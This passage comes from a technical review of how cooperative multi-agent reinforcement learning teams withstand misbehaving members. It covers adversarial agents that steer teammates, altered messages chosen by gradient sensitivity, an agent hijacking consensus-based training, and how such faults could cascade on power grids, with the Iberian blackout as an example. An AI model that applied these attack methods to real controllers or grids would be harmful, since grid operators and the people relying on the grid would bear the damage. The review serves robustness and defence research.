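KL( p(a₋ₘ | aₘ, s) ‖ p(a₋ₘ | a*ₘ, s) )

summed over future steps. Here aₘ is the action that agent m would normally take, a*ₘ is the action it takes instead, and a₋ₘ stands for the teammates' actions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The policy thus earns a high reward when its action makes the teammates behave very differently. In the navigation task, with misbehaviour in a quarter of the steps, it cost the team 0.60 landmarks, while misbehaviour at random moments cost 0.30. In the deception task, it did slightly less harm than random misbehaviour. Changing what teammates do is not always the most damaging option.

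Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to inputs outside the training data, but they report no measurement of how far the inputs or the networks' activations had moved from those seen in training. Their teams also have only two or three agents, so one agent is a large part of the team. Like the earlier StarCraft study, theirs does not include a comparison with a team that lacks the misbehaving agent.

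### Steering a majority

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, went further and trained one agent to steer its teammates towards particular mistakes. The name comes from social psychology, where a minority can sway a majority. The method needs no access to the teammates' networks. During training, one network predicts each teammate's next action, and another picks the action for each teammate that would hurt the team most in the long run. The misbehaving agent then learns from the reward

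r = r_adv + λ × influence

where r_adv rewards it for harming the team, the influence term is higher the closer the predicted actions come to the chosen mistakes, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Measuring influence is harder than it looks. A common measure is the mutual information between the misbehaving agent's action and a teammate's next action, given the state and what the teammates are doing now:

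mutual information = H(next action) − H(next action | misbehaving agent's action)

H stands for uncertainty. The difference is large if the agent's action changes what the teammate does, but also if the agent merely adapts to its teammate, so that its action reveals what the teammate was going to do anyway. The researchers therefore dropped the second term. When they put it back in a simulated running task, the attack became weaker than an older method that did not account for influence.

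In tests on teams trained with MAPPO, the attack did more damage than four other methods in 10 of 12 tasks. Six of the tasks were in StarCraft, and in the other six, several agents controlled the joints of one simulated robot. In a StarCraft battle of ten marines against eleven, the teammates split into two groups that arrived at different times, so the early group faced the whole enemy force alone. The teammates also stopped concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time. The harm went beyond the loss of one marine because the teammates' own actions changed.

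The physical test used ten e-puck2 robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. The researchers froze the policies, put the robots in an indoor arena and ran each attack ten times. Under the four older attacks, the misbehaving robot drove away and the others gathered as usual. Under minority influence, one robot joined the misbehaving one and the rest still gathered. Minority influence scored significantly higher on average than every other attack, but losing one extra robot is a modest effect, because nine robots can gather without a tenth, whereas a StarCraft team may need every unit to win.

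### False messages

For the recipient, a false message works like any other false observation. *Finding the Weakest Link* asks which messages, which recipient and which moments matter most. Its attacker knows the agents' networks, alters messages to one agent at a time and may change each message only slightly. To rank the messages, it calculates how strongly each number in a message affects the recipient's decision:

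P(i, j) = Σₖ | ∂L / ∂mᵢⱼₖ |

Here mᵢⱼₖ is the k-th number in the message from agent j to agent i, and L is a score for how the recipient rates its actions, which the attacker tries to push towards a mistake. A small change to a message with a high P has a large effect. Adding up P over each agent's most sensitive messages shows which agent to disturb and when.

The clearest results come from a traffic simulation with four intersections and up to 20 cars that share their full observations. Each car can only stop or go. The table compares three ways of choosing who receives a false message and when, each with false messages in about a quarter of the steps.

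| Basis for choosing recipient and moment | Attacked actions that changed | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.14 |
| Ratio of the highest to the lowest action score | 100% | 0.17 |
| Gap between the highest and the lowest action score | 96% | 8.08 |
| Sensitivity to messages | 99% | 13.55 |

All three methods reversed nearly every action they attacked, yet one caused almost no extra collisions and another caused more than 13 per episode. Each car has only two actions to choose from, so the difference must come from which car made the mistake and when. For example, driving into an occupied junction causes a crash, while stopping on an open road causes a delay.

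In this simulation, the attacker's choice of which messages to alter made little difference. Altering the most sensitive ones lowered the reward from −28 to −170, and altering random ones lowered it to −164. The choice mattered more in one version of a hunting game with three agents. At the highest attack rate, the reward fell from 35.6 to 20.8 with random messages and to 17.1 with the most sensitive ones. The sensitivity method did the most damage in half of the 30 combinations of task, type of communication and attack rate. In those cases, *Finding the Weakest Link* reports an average improvement of 42% over the older methods.

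Teams that had learned their own vocabulary of four short messages were much harder to disturb. In the same traffic simulation, collisions rose from 0.16 to 0.67 at worst. The attacker altered messages in transit and could move each one by a distance of only 1. Each message is a pair of numbers such as (1, 1) or (1, −1), and the two closest messages are 2 apart, so the attacker could distort a message but not turn it into a different one. A hijacked sender can send any message in the vocabulary, so this result does not show that learned messages are safe when a sender misbehaves.

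In a navigation task with shared observations, most attacks that sent false messages in a quarter of the steps helped the team, raising its reward from 1.56 to around 2. An optimally trained team could not gain from being misled, so this team had evidently not learned its task very well. Weak training may also explain some of the other results. The study did not test delayed messages, noisy channels or any defence.

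### Taking over the learning process

Misbehaviour during operation leaves the teammates' policies as they were. In training, it can change the policies themselves, and one common design makes this surprisingly easy. In consensus-based training there is no central program. Each agent has a private reward, and the team tries to maximise the average of all the rewards. Each agent keeps its own critic and its own estimate of the team's reward, and updates both from its private reward. It then sends the parameters to its neighbours and replaces its own with a weighted average:

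vᵢ ← Σⱼ c(i, j) × ṽⱼ

Here ṽⱼ are agent j's parameters after its latest update, and the weights c(i, j) add up to 1 for each agent i. Repeated averaging spreads information about every agent's rewards through the network without any agent revealing its own.

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied what happens if one agent skips the averaging but keeps sending its parameters. For example, in a group of five agents that all communicate with one another, a parameter might start at 0 for four of them and at 10 for the fifth, which ignores the others. If each of the four gives every agent's value, including its own, a weight of 1/5, they move to 2 after one round of averaging, 3.6 after two, about 4.9 after three and about 9.9 after 20, while the fifth stays at 10.

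In real training, the four also keep learning from their own rewards, which pulls them away from the fifth agent's value. But the algorithm has to shrink its learning steps towards zero to converge, while the averaging stays at full strength, so all the agents end up with the fifth agent's parameters. Each agent then improves its policy using a critic that counts only the fifth agent's reward. Figura and colleagues prove that the network ends up maximising the fifth agent's objective, at least locally, meaning that small changes to the policies would bring no further gain.

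A simulation of five agents on a six-by-six grid shows how this happens. Each agent had its own target cell and lost reward for its distance from the target and for collisions. After 200 training episodes, a normal team reached all five targets. When one agent ignored the others, only that agent reached its target. Its objective was only to increase its own reward, not to harm the others. A software fault that made an agent discard incoming parameters but keep sending its own would have the same effect, because the selfish agent's algorithm differs from the others' in no other way.

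The proof assumes exactly one such agent, a state that every agent can observe, and critics that are linear in their parameters. It does not cover the neural networks used in the grid experiment. Centralised training with decentralised execution avoids this particular problem, because a single program trains all the agents and no agent can opt out of an averaging step. Networks of agents that learn without a central program need some protection, such as the filters researchers have since developed to discard outlying parameters.

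### Which agent, and when

An operator with hundreds of devices can't protect all of them equally and will want to know which ones matter most. These are not necessarily the agents with the most connections, as Li and colleagues found in their study of vulnerable agents, which tested systems of 50 to 400 agents in a simulated battle, the taxi service and a rule-based model of flocking. In the battle with 18 misbehaving agents out of 144, choosing the agents that could observe the most teammates cut the team's reward to 693, compared with 731 for a random choice and 505 for the search algorithm's choice. Units in the middle of the crowd have many neighbours but do little fighting, while those on the front line earn most of the team's reward. In the taxi service, the most important agents were those near the centre, where the requests are.

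In 17 of 18 tasks, one of the researchers' two search methods found the most harmful group. The choice of agents matters more in some tasks than in others, however. In a smaller battle with the same share of misbehaving agents, 8 out of 64, the best method reached 282 and a random choice 298, a difference well within the variation between runs. Every task had at least four misbehaving agents, so the only evidence on single agents comes from the estimated values.

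Timing can matter as much as position. Liu and colleagues compared misbehaviour at random moments with misbehaviour when the agent's policy most strongly preferred one action, on the theory that the right action matters at those moments. With one marine misbehaving in a quarter of the steps, the team won 32% of its StarCraft games when the moments were random and 18% when they were chosen. Without access to the policies, the figures were 47.5% and 13.5%. In the navigation task, timing made no difference at the same rate of misbehaviour, presumably because covering a landmark is useful at almost any moment.

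Which agents matter most can also change after one agent is disturbed. Teammates often compensate for a disturbed agent, for instance by moving to guard it. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this. The attack forces one randomly chosen agent to take a harmful action for a single step, then does the same over the next three steps to the teammates most likely to respond. To find them, it estimates how each teammate's action scores would have to change to make up for the lost team value, and picks those with the largest changes. The attack is launched once or twice per game, when a planning model predicts it will do the most damage.

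The average win rates of ordinary QMIX teams on six StarCraft maps were:

| Disturbance | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| Random agents, moments and actions | 78.6% |
| Trained attackers that each target one agent at a time | 69.6% |
| One agent, then those that respond | 39.4% |

The averages combine very different results. Under the last kind of attack, the team still won 84% of its games on one map but only about 10% on another. Part of the damage occurs because this attack can disturb several agents in the same step. But the attack was weaker when Lee and colleagues chose the follow-up agents and the timing at random, which they tested on two of the maps. It was also weaker when they chose the teammates closest to the first agent instead of those most likely to respond.

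These experiments involve more than one misbehaving agent, but they are relevant to testing for a single one. A team may pass a test that disturbs one agent at a time because a few teammates make up for the loss. The test would not show how heavily the team then relies on those teammates, or what happens if the same fault or intruder reaches them too.

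## Whether better cooperation makes a team more robust

An operator can measure how well a team performs when every agent works properly, but cannot test every possible fault. If this undisturbed score also predicted how well the team copes with a disturbance, tuning the team for the best score would make it safer too. Li and colleagues examined whether it does in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience*, the largest study of the question, which used about 230,000 GPU hours. They call the undisturbed reward J(π) "cooperation" and compare it with the measures of robustness and resilience defined earlier.

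### 82,620 evaluations

The researchers trained teams on 18 tasks with three algorithms: MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for agents that each have their own policy network. Starting from default training settings, they changed one setting at a time, such as the network size or the learning rate, which gave 34 configurations. They trained each with five random seeds, froze the policies and evaluated every team once undisturbed, 13 times during a disturbance and 13 times after one. That makes 5 × 18 × 34 = 3,060 trained teams and 3,060 × 27 = 82,620 evaluations.

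Twelve of the tasks involve simulated robot hands or quadrotors. Three are the voltage-control tasks of Wang and colleagues, which use real Portuguese consumption and Belgian solar data. In the remaining three, agents control the traffic signals of an artificial five-by-five street grid or the speeds of cars in a line. Li and colleagues left out a signal task modelled on the streets of Monaco because its agents differ in what they observe and do.

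Six of the 13 disturbances alter observations and six alter actions. In each group, the changes are random, chosen to do the most harm at that moment, or learned to do the most harm over time, and they affect either one agent or all of them. The thirteenth changes the environment, such as the size of obstacles, and its result is the worst from 50 random variations.

The earlier disturbance budgets for actions, 0.2 when one agent is disturbed and 0.1 per agent when all are, also limit how far readings can shift. When actions are altered, one disturbed agent produces on average 0.2 bad actions per step, whatever the team's size. Disturbing all agents also produces an average of 0.2 per step in a team of two, but 3.8 in a team of 38 inverters. The two kinds of test are therefore equally severe for a pair of robots but differ greatly in severity for a large grid.

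The paper describes one test inconsistently. Its main text gives a budget of 0.2 for every disturbance of one agent's actions, but an appendix says that in the learned version the agent takes bad actions with probability 1, which is full control. So at most one of the 13 disturbances gives full control of an agent.

### What the undisturbed score predicts

Li and colleagues calculated how closely robustness was correlated with cooperation under each kind of disturbance. The correlation was strong under mild disturbances and weakened roughly linearly as disturbances reduced the teams' reward more. This linear trend had a coefficient of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience (p < 0.001 for both). These coefficients measure how steadily the correlation with cooperation weakened, not the strength of that correlation.

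Cooperation and robustness are closely linked under mild disturbances partly because of how they are defined. If a disturbance changes nothing, the two scores are equal, so if it changes very little, they must be nearly equal. Configurations that failed to learn also strengthen the correlation, because they score badly with or without a disturbance. It is more informative that the link weakens under severe disturbances, when an operator would most need it.

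The pattern was less clear for disturbed actions, the type of disturbance closest to a misbehaving agent. The coefficient for the trend in robustness was 0.37, which could easily be chance (p = 0.19). It rose to 0.69 when the researchers removed MADDPG, which had been unusually robust to a single disturbed agent. But they removed it after examining the results, and the two remaining algorithms are closely related.

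None of this shows that better cooperation causes robustness, since a well-chosen learning rate may improve both. Tracking teams during training is more informative. Robustness and resilience kept changing after cooperation had levelled off, so two versions of a team with nearly the same cooperation score could differ in how well they withstood a disturbance. When Li and colleagues kept the version with the best combined score instead of the last one, cooperation rose by 2.85%, resilience by 2.48% and robustness by 13.62%. Some gain was guaranteed because they chose the version using the same scores, but robustness had much more room to improve than cooperation did.

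A team could also be robust during a severe disturbance without being resilient afterward. In one task, two quadrotors reached their shared goal despite extra and larger obstacles. After the disturbance ended, they started again close to the goal, though they had learned to approach it from farther away. They accelerated too fast, overshot the goal and struggled to settle.

All three algorithms adjust policies directly by following a gradient, so the study does not cover methods based on action scores, such as QMIX. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) tested such methods and found that training for robustness did not necessarily reduce performance without disturbances, and in several cases improved it. In its StarCraft test, noise distorted every agent's view of the enemy's position, so this result does not extend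 to a single hostile agent either.

### Passing one test and failing another

A team that withstands false readings may not withstand wrong actions. Li and colleagues found that teams that did well under one disturbance of observations tended to do well under others of the same type, but the correlations between observation, action and environment disturbances were significantly lower (F(2, 153) = 9.53, p < 0.001 for robustness). They report a similar gap between disturbances of one agent and of all agents (F(1, 142) = 4.36, p < 0.05), so a team that tolerates slightly noisy sensors everywhere may fail when one sensor is badly wrong.

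The evidence for the second gap is weaker than it looks. Thirteen disturbances form 78 pairs, but the first test's degrees of freedom imply 156 data points, so Li and colleagues seem to have counted every pair twice. The second test's imply 144 points, the full 12-by-12 table, which would include each disturbance's correlation with itself. Counting each pair once would roughly halve both F values. The difference between types of disturbance would still be significant at the 5% level, but the difference between one agent and all agents probably would not. They also call the groups "uncorrelated", although their test can only show that correlations are lower between groups than within them.

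Despite these objections, the practical advice for engineers still holds, which is to test each type of disturbance separately and to test single agents as well as the whole team. The researchers cite earlier cases consistent with this advice, such as the defence in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, which withstood wrong actions but remained vulnerable to false observations.

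### Practice with imperfect teammates

The three algorithms did not differ significantly in overall robustness, but MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions, and MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to disturbed observations. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to how its agents explore. MADDPG adds random noise to every action until training ends, so each agent keeps practising with teammates that act slightly wrong. MAPPO and HAPPO use an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping actions unpredictable, which has most effect early in training. As training converges, their policies become nearly deterministic, and the agents get little further practice with unexpected actions.

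Their explanation for observations is less convincing. They credit the central critic of MAPPO and HAPPO, but MADDPG has central critics too.

Stronger exploration improved MAPPO and HAPPO on all three measures (t(107) = 6.64, p < 0.001). This result has some theoretical support. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that training with an entropy bonus maximises a lower bound on a robust objective, which protects the policy against some changes in the reward and in how the environment responds. From a single agent's perspective, a misbehaving teammate changes how the environment responds. But the guarantee covers only a limited set of changes, and those caused by a hijacked teammate may well not be among them.

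With MADDPG, the effect of more noise depended on the task. Too much noise pushed well-trained teams into bad situations and made their policies worse.

### One policy for every agent

MAPPO teams usually share one policy network among all agents of the same kind, which is called parameter sharing. As *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) explains, every agent's experience trains the same network, which can make training faster and more stable. Parameter sharing also makes agents of the same kind behave identically. Engineers can allow some differences by adding an identity number to each agent's observations.

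Sharing one policy network also gives every agent the same weaknesses. Suppose a policy mishandles 5% of unusual readings, and a stuck inverter causes such a reading at all 38 inverters in a grid. If the inverters had separate policies that failed independently, about two would fail on average, and ten or more would fail about once in 80,000 cases. With one shared policy and the same reading everywhere, all 38 would fail together in 5% of cases. The real difference is smaller, because policies trained side by side are not fully independent and readings vary across a grid. But a shared policy's errors also tend to be in the same direction, so their effects add up along a power line.

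Li and colleagues found that sharing a policy reduced cooperation, robustness and resilience on average (t(161) = 7.01, p < 0.001), and they name this common vulnerability as one reason. Their data cannot separate it from the simpler explanation that agents with one policy find it harder to specialise and so perform worse from the start. In support, they cite an example from *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where the best result a shared policy can reach gets exponentially worse as agents are added. That example concerns cooperation without a disturbance.

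*System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) provides a cleaner comparison. Two identical simulated robots, joined by a bar with an off-centre load, had to pass through a gap. Teams with a shared policy and teams with separate policies both learned to earn the maximum reward. The researchers then froze the policies and added noise to the observations, which reduced the reward more for teams with a shared policy. Teams that cooperated equally well were therefore not equally robust. However, the noise affected both robots, not just one, and a test with two robots cannot show how an error spreads through dozens of agents.

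Separate policies can also help a team that keeps learning. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) describes two linked robots of different sizes that must get through two gaps. When one gap became too narrow for the larger robot, success fell to about 50% both for robots with separate policies and for robots with a shared policy. The robots with separate policies learned to send the larger one to the wider gap, and they retained this skill when the same disturbance returned later, while the robots with a shared policy failed again.

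Sharing a network may even interfere with the exploration that Li and colleagues recommend. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 900 agents that shared one network and chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Cooperation collapsed as exploration increased, and splitting the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, reduced the damage. These agents had individual rewards and an incentive to exploit one another, so the result is only an analogy for teams with a shared objective.

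Giving each agent its own network instead of a shared one lowers performance in some tasks. When Li and colleagues did this in a StarCraft battle with three marines, MAPPO's reward fell from 18.62 to 11.58. With a simulated four-legged robot whose joints need different movements, the same change raised the reward from about 12,300 to 17,300. They recommend a shared network for agents that are truly alike and separate networks for the rest.

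### How much tuning achieves

Li and colleagues chose the best training settings for each task, which raised cooperation by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34% on average, without any purpose-built defence. These percentages appear to be relative to the improvement that default training made over an untrained team. For example, if an untrained team scores 20 under a disturbance and a team trained with default settings scores 70, a 34.78% gain in robustness would raise the score to about 87.

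The figures probably overstate what an operator would gain against a new kind of fault, because the researchers selected the settings by their combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience, and then reported the gains on those same three measures. But the settings also raised the robustness of ERNIE, an existing defence, by 65.83%, though apparently on the same tasks.

Some of the advice for individual settings also fails when engineers combine the settings. Li and colleagues fitted a regression to estimate how much of the gain from changing one setting alone remains in the best combination for a task. A weight of 1 means the whole gain remains, and a negative weight means it becomes a loss.

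| Change in training | Average effect on its own | Weight in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Critic learns faster than the policies | Better | 0.78 |
| No rescaling of the critic's targets (PopArt off) | Better | 2.05 |
| No averaging of advantage estimates over several time spans (GAE off) | Better | −0.57 |
| Leaky ReLU as the network's activation function | Better | −0.24 |
| Shared policy network | Worse | 0.89 |

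Sharing has a positive weight because the best combinations include it mainly where it helps, as in the traffic tasks. The negative weights for GAE and Leaky ReLU are harder to reconcile with the paper's advice to turn GAE off and Leaky ReLU on. The evidence is stronger for a faster-learning critic, which helped both alone and in combination.

Even so, changing a single setting had a larger effect than changing the algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. One such change altered cooperation by up to 190% and robustness by up to 1,123%. Percentages this large can arise when training with the default settings gained very little, but they suggest that a setting with a modest effect on the normal score can have a drastic effect under disturbance.

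### Results for the voltage-control grids

Li and colleagues present their voltage-control scores as charts without exact values, and most of their statistics pool all 18 tasks, two thirds of which involve robots. A few findings concern the grids directly, including that parameter sharing worked less well there, which the researchers attribute to nodes that need different strategies. Engineers still use parameter sharing on these grids. For example, the agents in *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (2024) share one policy network and each receive an identity number.

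A shorter planning horizon helped. With three-minute steps, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the weight of a reward an hour ahead from 82% to 12%. This suits a simulator in which sunshine and demand follow recorded data regardless of what the inverters do, so a wrong set-point has few lasting effects. A short horizon would be riskier in a system where errors accumulate, like the two nodes whose waiting tasks piled up.

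The environment test for the grids is flawed because it varies the voltage limits as well as solar output and demand. The upper limit ranges from 0.705 to 1.305 per unit and the lower one from 0.65 to 1.25. If the test draws them independently, the upper limit falls below the lower one in about 41% of draws, leaving no acceptable voltage. The test reports the worst of 50 draws, so a poor result may reflect an impossible task rather than a fragile team.

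The advice to choose MAPPO or HAPPO against false observations also needs caution on a power grid, because MAPPO performs much worse than MADDPG there even without a disturbance. In *Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (2024), MADDPG scored 98.2 and MAPPO 78.2 on the grid with 22 inverters, and 86.0 and 58.4 on the grid with 38. The scores are apparently the percentage of time with all voltages within limits. On the larger grid, a disturbance would have to lower MADDPG's score by more than 27.6 points before it did worse than MAPPO without a disturbance.

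## Power grids: from one wrong set-point to an overload

In a simulator, a wrong set-point reduces the team's reward. On a real grid, the consequences depend on the physical limits of the equipment and on the automatic switches that disconnect a line or plant when it exceeds those limits. Disconnecting a line protects it, but the power then flows through the remaining lines, which may exceed their own limits.

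### Limits and protection

Current heats a power line, making it expand and sag towards the ground. Each line therefore has a thermal limit, the most current it can carry continuously. Engineers often express this limit as power, in megawatts (MW). Heating takes time, so a line can usually withstand a slight overload for some minutes, but a heavy one has to end much sooner.

Voltage must stay between an upper and a lower limit. Voltage that is too high damages insulation and electronics, while voltage that is too low makes many devices draw more current, which lowers the voltage further. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, as on the street with solar roofs.

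Frequency, unlike voltage, is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid. In Europe it is 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles per second. If customers draw more power than the power stations supply, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Surplus generation makes it rise.

Protective relays enforce these limits. A relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one point and opens a circuit breaker when the measurement passes a fixed setting, sometimes after a delay. This disconnection is called a trip. Engineers choose the setting to protect one line or plant, and the relay has no information about how a trip will affect neighbouring lines and plants.

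### Three lines and a battery

Electric power divides among all the lines between two places according to their electrical properties. When one line trips, its share moves to the others almost at once. Operators prepare for this with the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid with N elements to stay within its limits after the loss of any one of them.

Suppose three equal lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 195 MW from a power station to a town. The town has a 30 MW battery, which is idle. Then the battery's controller, acting on false data, orders it to charge at full power.

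| | Total flow | On each of three lines | On each of two lines after an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery idle | 195 MW | 65 MW | 97.5 MW |
| Battery charging | 225 MW | 75 MW | 112.5 MW |

No line exceeds its rating when the battery starts to charge, so nothing trips. Later, lightning disconnects one of the lines, an ordinary outage that the operators had planned for. The other two now carry 112.5 MW each. When one of them trips, the last line has to carry all 225 MW. It trips too, and the town loses its supply.

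The N-1 criterion limits the total flow on n equal lines of rating R to (n − 1) × R, which is 200 MW here. The original flow of 195 MW was only 5 MW below that limit, although the lines had 105 MW of unused rating between them. A reward that penalises only actual overloads gives the same score at 195 MW and at 225 MW, so it would not train cooperative agents to keep the flow below 200 MW.

Operators of large grids guard against this with software that regularly calculates what each possible outage would do. With correct measurements, the software would have flagged the 112.5 MW in advance, and the operators could have stopped the battery. The accident can happen only if lightning strikes before they react or the false data also reaches the control room. Such software is much less common on the local networks that connect most rooftop solar panels.

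If the battery had broken down, the lines would have kept carrying 195 MW, and the lightning would have done no harm. The N-1 criterion covers the loss of a device, which removes its contribution, but a misbehaving device can also do the opposite of what it should. A battery that should supply power P but draws P instead changes the balance by 2P, twice as much as a breakdown would. An inverter can do the same with reactive power. A breakdown is also easier to handle because it usually triggers an alarm and the other controllers need to adjust only once, whereas a misbehaving device can change its output again after they have adjusted.

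Some devices can do no more harm by misbehaving than by going offline. A solar plant, for example, can't draw much active power, so during a generation shortage, the worst it can do with active power is roughly to stop supplying it.

### Learned controllers and the loss of a line

Training for low operating cost does not by itself produce N-1 security. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested leading entries from Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition in which one learned controller operates a simulated transmission grid. Every five minutes, the controller can switch lines at substations and change generator output.

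The attacker in these tests disconnected one line at a time, at most once every 50 steps. It could choose from about a sixth of the lines, and the researchers had excluded those whose loss caused an immediate blackout. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 864, that two competition winners from 2020 lasted before a blackout.

| Lines disconnected | KAIST controller | PARL controller |
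|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 864 |
| Chosen at random | 55 | 104 |
| Chosen by a trained attacker | 35 | 7 |

The attacker can disconnect at most two lines in 55 steps, which means the KAIST controller often failed after one or two random outages. A human operator would be expected to survive these. The tests don't show whether the controller left too little spare capacity beforehand or responded badly afterwards.

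In one run, the attacker cut the line between stations 9 and 10, and the line between stations 4 and 5 exceeded its limit within one step. By the sixth step the overload had spread to several lines, and a blackout soon followed.

The tests also add to the evidence that a good score on an undisturbed grid is a poor guide to robustness. On a scale where 100 is the best possible result and 0 is the result of doing nothing on an undisturbed grid, the KAIST controller scored 47.9 undisturbed and the third-placed NANYANG controller scored 2.7. Against an attacker that had trained on a third, much weaker controller, KAIST fell to −23.1 and NANYANG only to −6.8. The order depends on the attacker, though, as the two scored about the same against one that had trained on NANYANG itself.

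Pan and colleagues studied a single controller on a grid that loses a power line, not a team with a misbehaving member. Their results describe how the grid behaves after something goes wrong, whoever caused it.

### A voltage cascade: the Iberian blackout

Voltage problems can spread even when no line is overloaded. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power this way in about 90 seconds. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official investigation for the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including fixed control rules, equipment that people had to switch by hand and unsuitable relay settings. No learned policy caused it, and a Spanish government inquiry ruled out a cyberattack, according to the trade publication Enlit World.

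In the half hour before the collapse, power and frequency had begun to oscillate. The operators calmed the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), this also raised the voltage. The side effect follows from the physics of long lines, which both absorb and produce reactive power:

net reactive power absorbed ≈ X × I² − B × V²

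Here I is the current, V is the voltage, and X and B are constants of the line. A lightly loaded line carries less current, so it absorbs less but still produces as much, which raises the voltage.

The last minute and a half went as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW |
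| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |

Many of the renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to the active power they supplied, whatever the voltage. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) use a power factor of 0.98, which gives a proportion of about 0.2. The 500 MW reduction therefore cut the reactive power they absorbed by about 100 MVAr (megavars, the unit of reactive power). Absorbing reactive power holds voltage down, so the plants' control rule made them do less to limit the voltage when it was already rising.

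The plants behind the Granada transformer were absorbing 165 MVAr when it tripped. Losing that absorption raised the voltage at other plants, whose relays then tripped them too. Leaving out a correction for transformers, Albustami and Taha express the effect of one trip on another plant's relay as

K = S × Q / h

where Q is the absorption that the trip removes, S is how much the voltage at the other plant rises for each megavar lost, and h is the margin between that plant's voltage and its relay setting. A relay without a delay trips its plant if K reaches 1.

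With an illustrative S of 0.02 kilovolts (kV) per megavar (MVAr), the loss of 165 MVAr raises the voltage by 3.3 kV. A plant with a 3 kV margin trips, and its absorption is lost too. A plant with a 10 kV margin stays connected, but two more trips of the same size would leave it with a margin of only 0.1 kV.

Some of these margins were tiny. Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, but required some generators to stay connected only up to that voltage. The investigators also found relays set below the required level and relays that tripped without delay.

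The voltage on the main grid near Granada was 417.9 kV just before the trip, 4.5% above nominal. A controller rewarded for keeping the main grid within 5% of nominal would have registered no violation. But relays often measure the voltage behind a transformer, where it can be too high while the main grid is still within its limits.

The grid's defences were designed for other problems. Operators had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had to switch in the rest by hand. The automatic emergency scheme disconnected customers when the frequency fell, as intended. Disconnecting customers can help when generation is short, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage further. Power Magazine reports that in the investigators' simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could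 have prevented the cascade, while more rotating mass in the generators would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

A misbehaving controller could start the same kind of cascade without tripping anything. If the Granada plants had switched from absorbing 165 MVAr to supplying 165 MVAr, assuming their equipment allowed it, the change would have been 330 MVAr, twice the change the actual trip caused.

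The investigators' recommendations include having renewable plants respond to voltage instead of keeping a fixed power factor, and having reactors switch automatically. Both changes are sensible after a cascade that moved faster than operators could respond, but they also make the grid's safety depend more on automatic controllers. Those controllers could use learned policies, though conventional control rules would also meet the recommendations.

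### Frequency control with one noisy area

Large grids consist of control areas joined by tie lines. Each area tries to keep both the frequency and its exchange with its neighbours at the planned values. The usual measure of its success is the area control error:

ACE = ΔP + β × Δf

ΔP is how far the area's exports are above plan, Δf is how far the frequency is above nominal, and β converts hertz into megawatts. Suppose β is 400 MW per hertz, the frequency is 0.05 Hz below nominal and the area imports 20 MW more than planned. The error is −20 − 20 = −40 MW, so the area's generators should produce 40 MW more. If a false reading shows the frequency 0.05 Hz above nominal instead, the calculated error is −20 + 20 = 0, and a conventional controller leaves the generators as they are.

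Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui (2026), in *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, replaced the conventional controllers of three areas with agents trained by MADDPG. Their simulated grid is a standard test system with 39 buses (nodes) and nine generators. Each agent observes five quantities from its own area: frequency deviation, tie-line deviation, the generators' mechanical power, the accumulated ACE and its rate of change.

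After training, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the first two observations in area 1. Larger errors would be more likely to trigger the checks for bad data that control centres already use. Control in area 1 deteriorated severely, and the other two areas were disturbed as well, although nobody had touched their readings. The disturbance reached them through the physical grid. When area 1's generators produce the wrong amount of power, the frequency there changes, and so does the flow on the tie lines:

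rate of change of tie-line flow = 2π × T × (Δf₁ − Δf₂)

T measures how strongly the line couples the two areas. Area 2 then has to correct an imbalance that area 1 created.

The attack ended after 60 seconds, but its effects lasted several seconds longer. Dini and colleagues attribute this to the accumulated ACE, which doesn't return to zero as soon as the readings are correct again. If the noise altered only the first two observations, as they describe, the accumulated value was a correct record of real errors, and the agent kept responding to those errors after the attack ended.

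To explain why small errors matter so much, the researchers use the Jacobian of the policy, a table of how strongly each output responds to each input. For a small error δ in the observation o, the action changes by approximately
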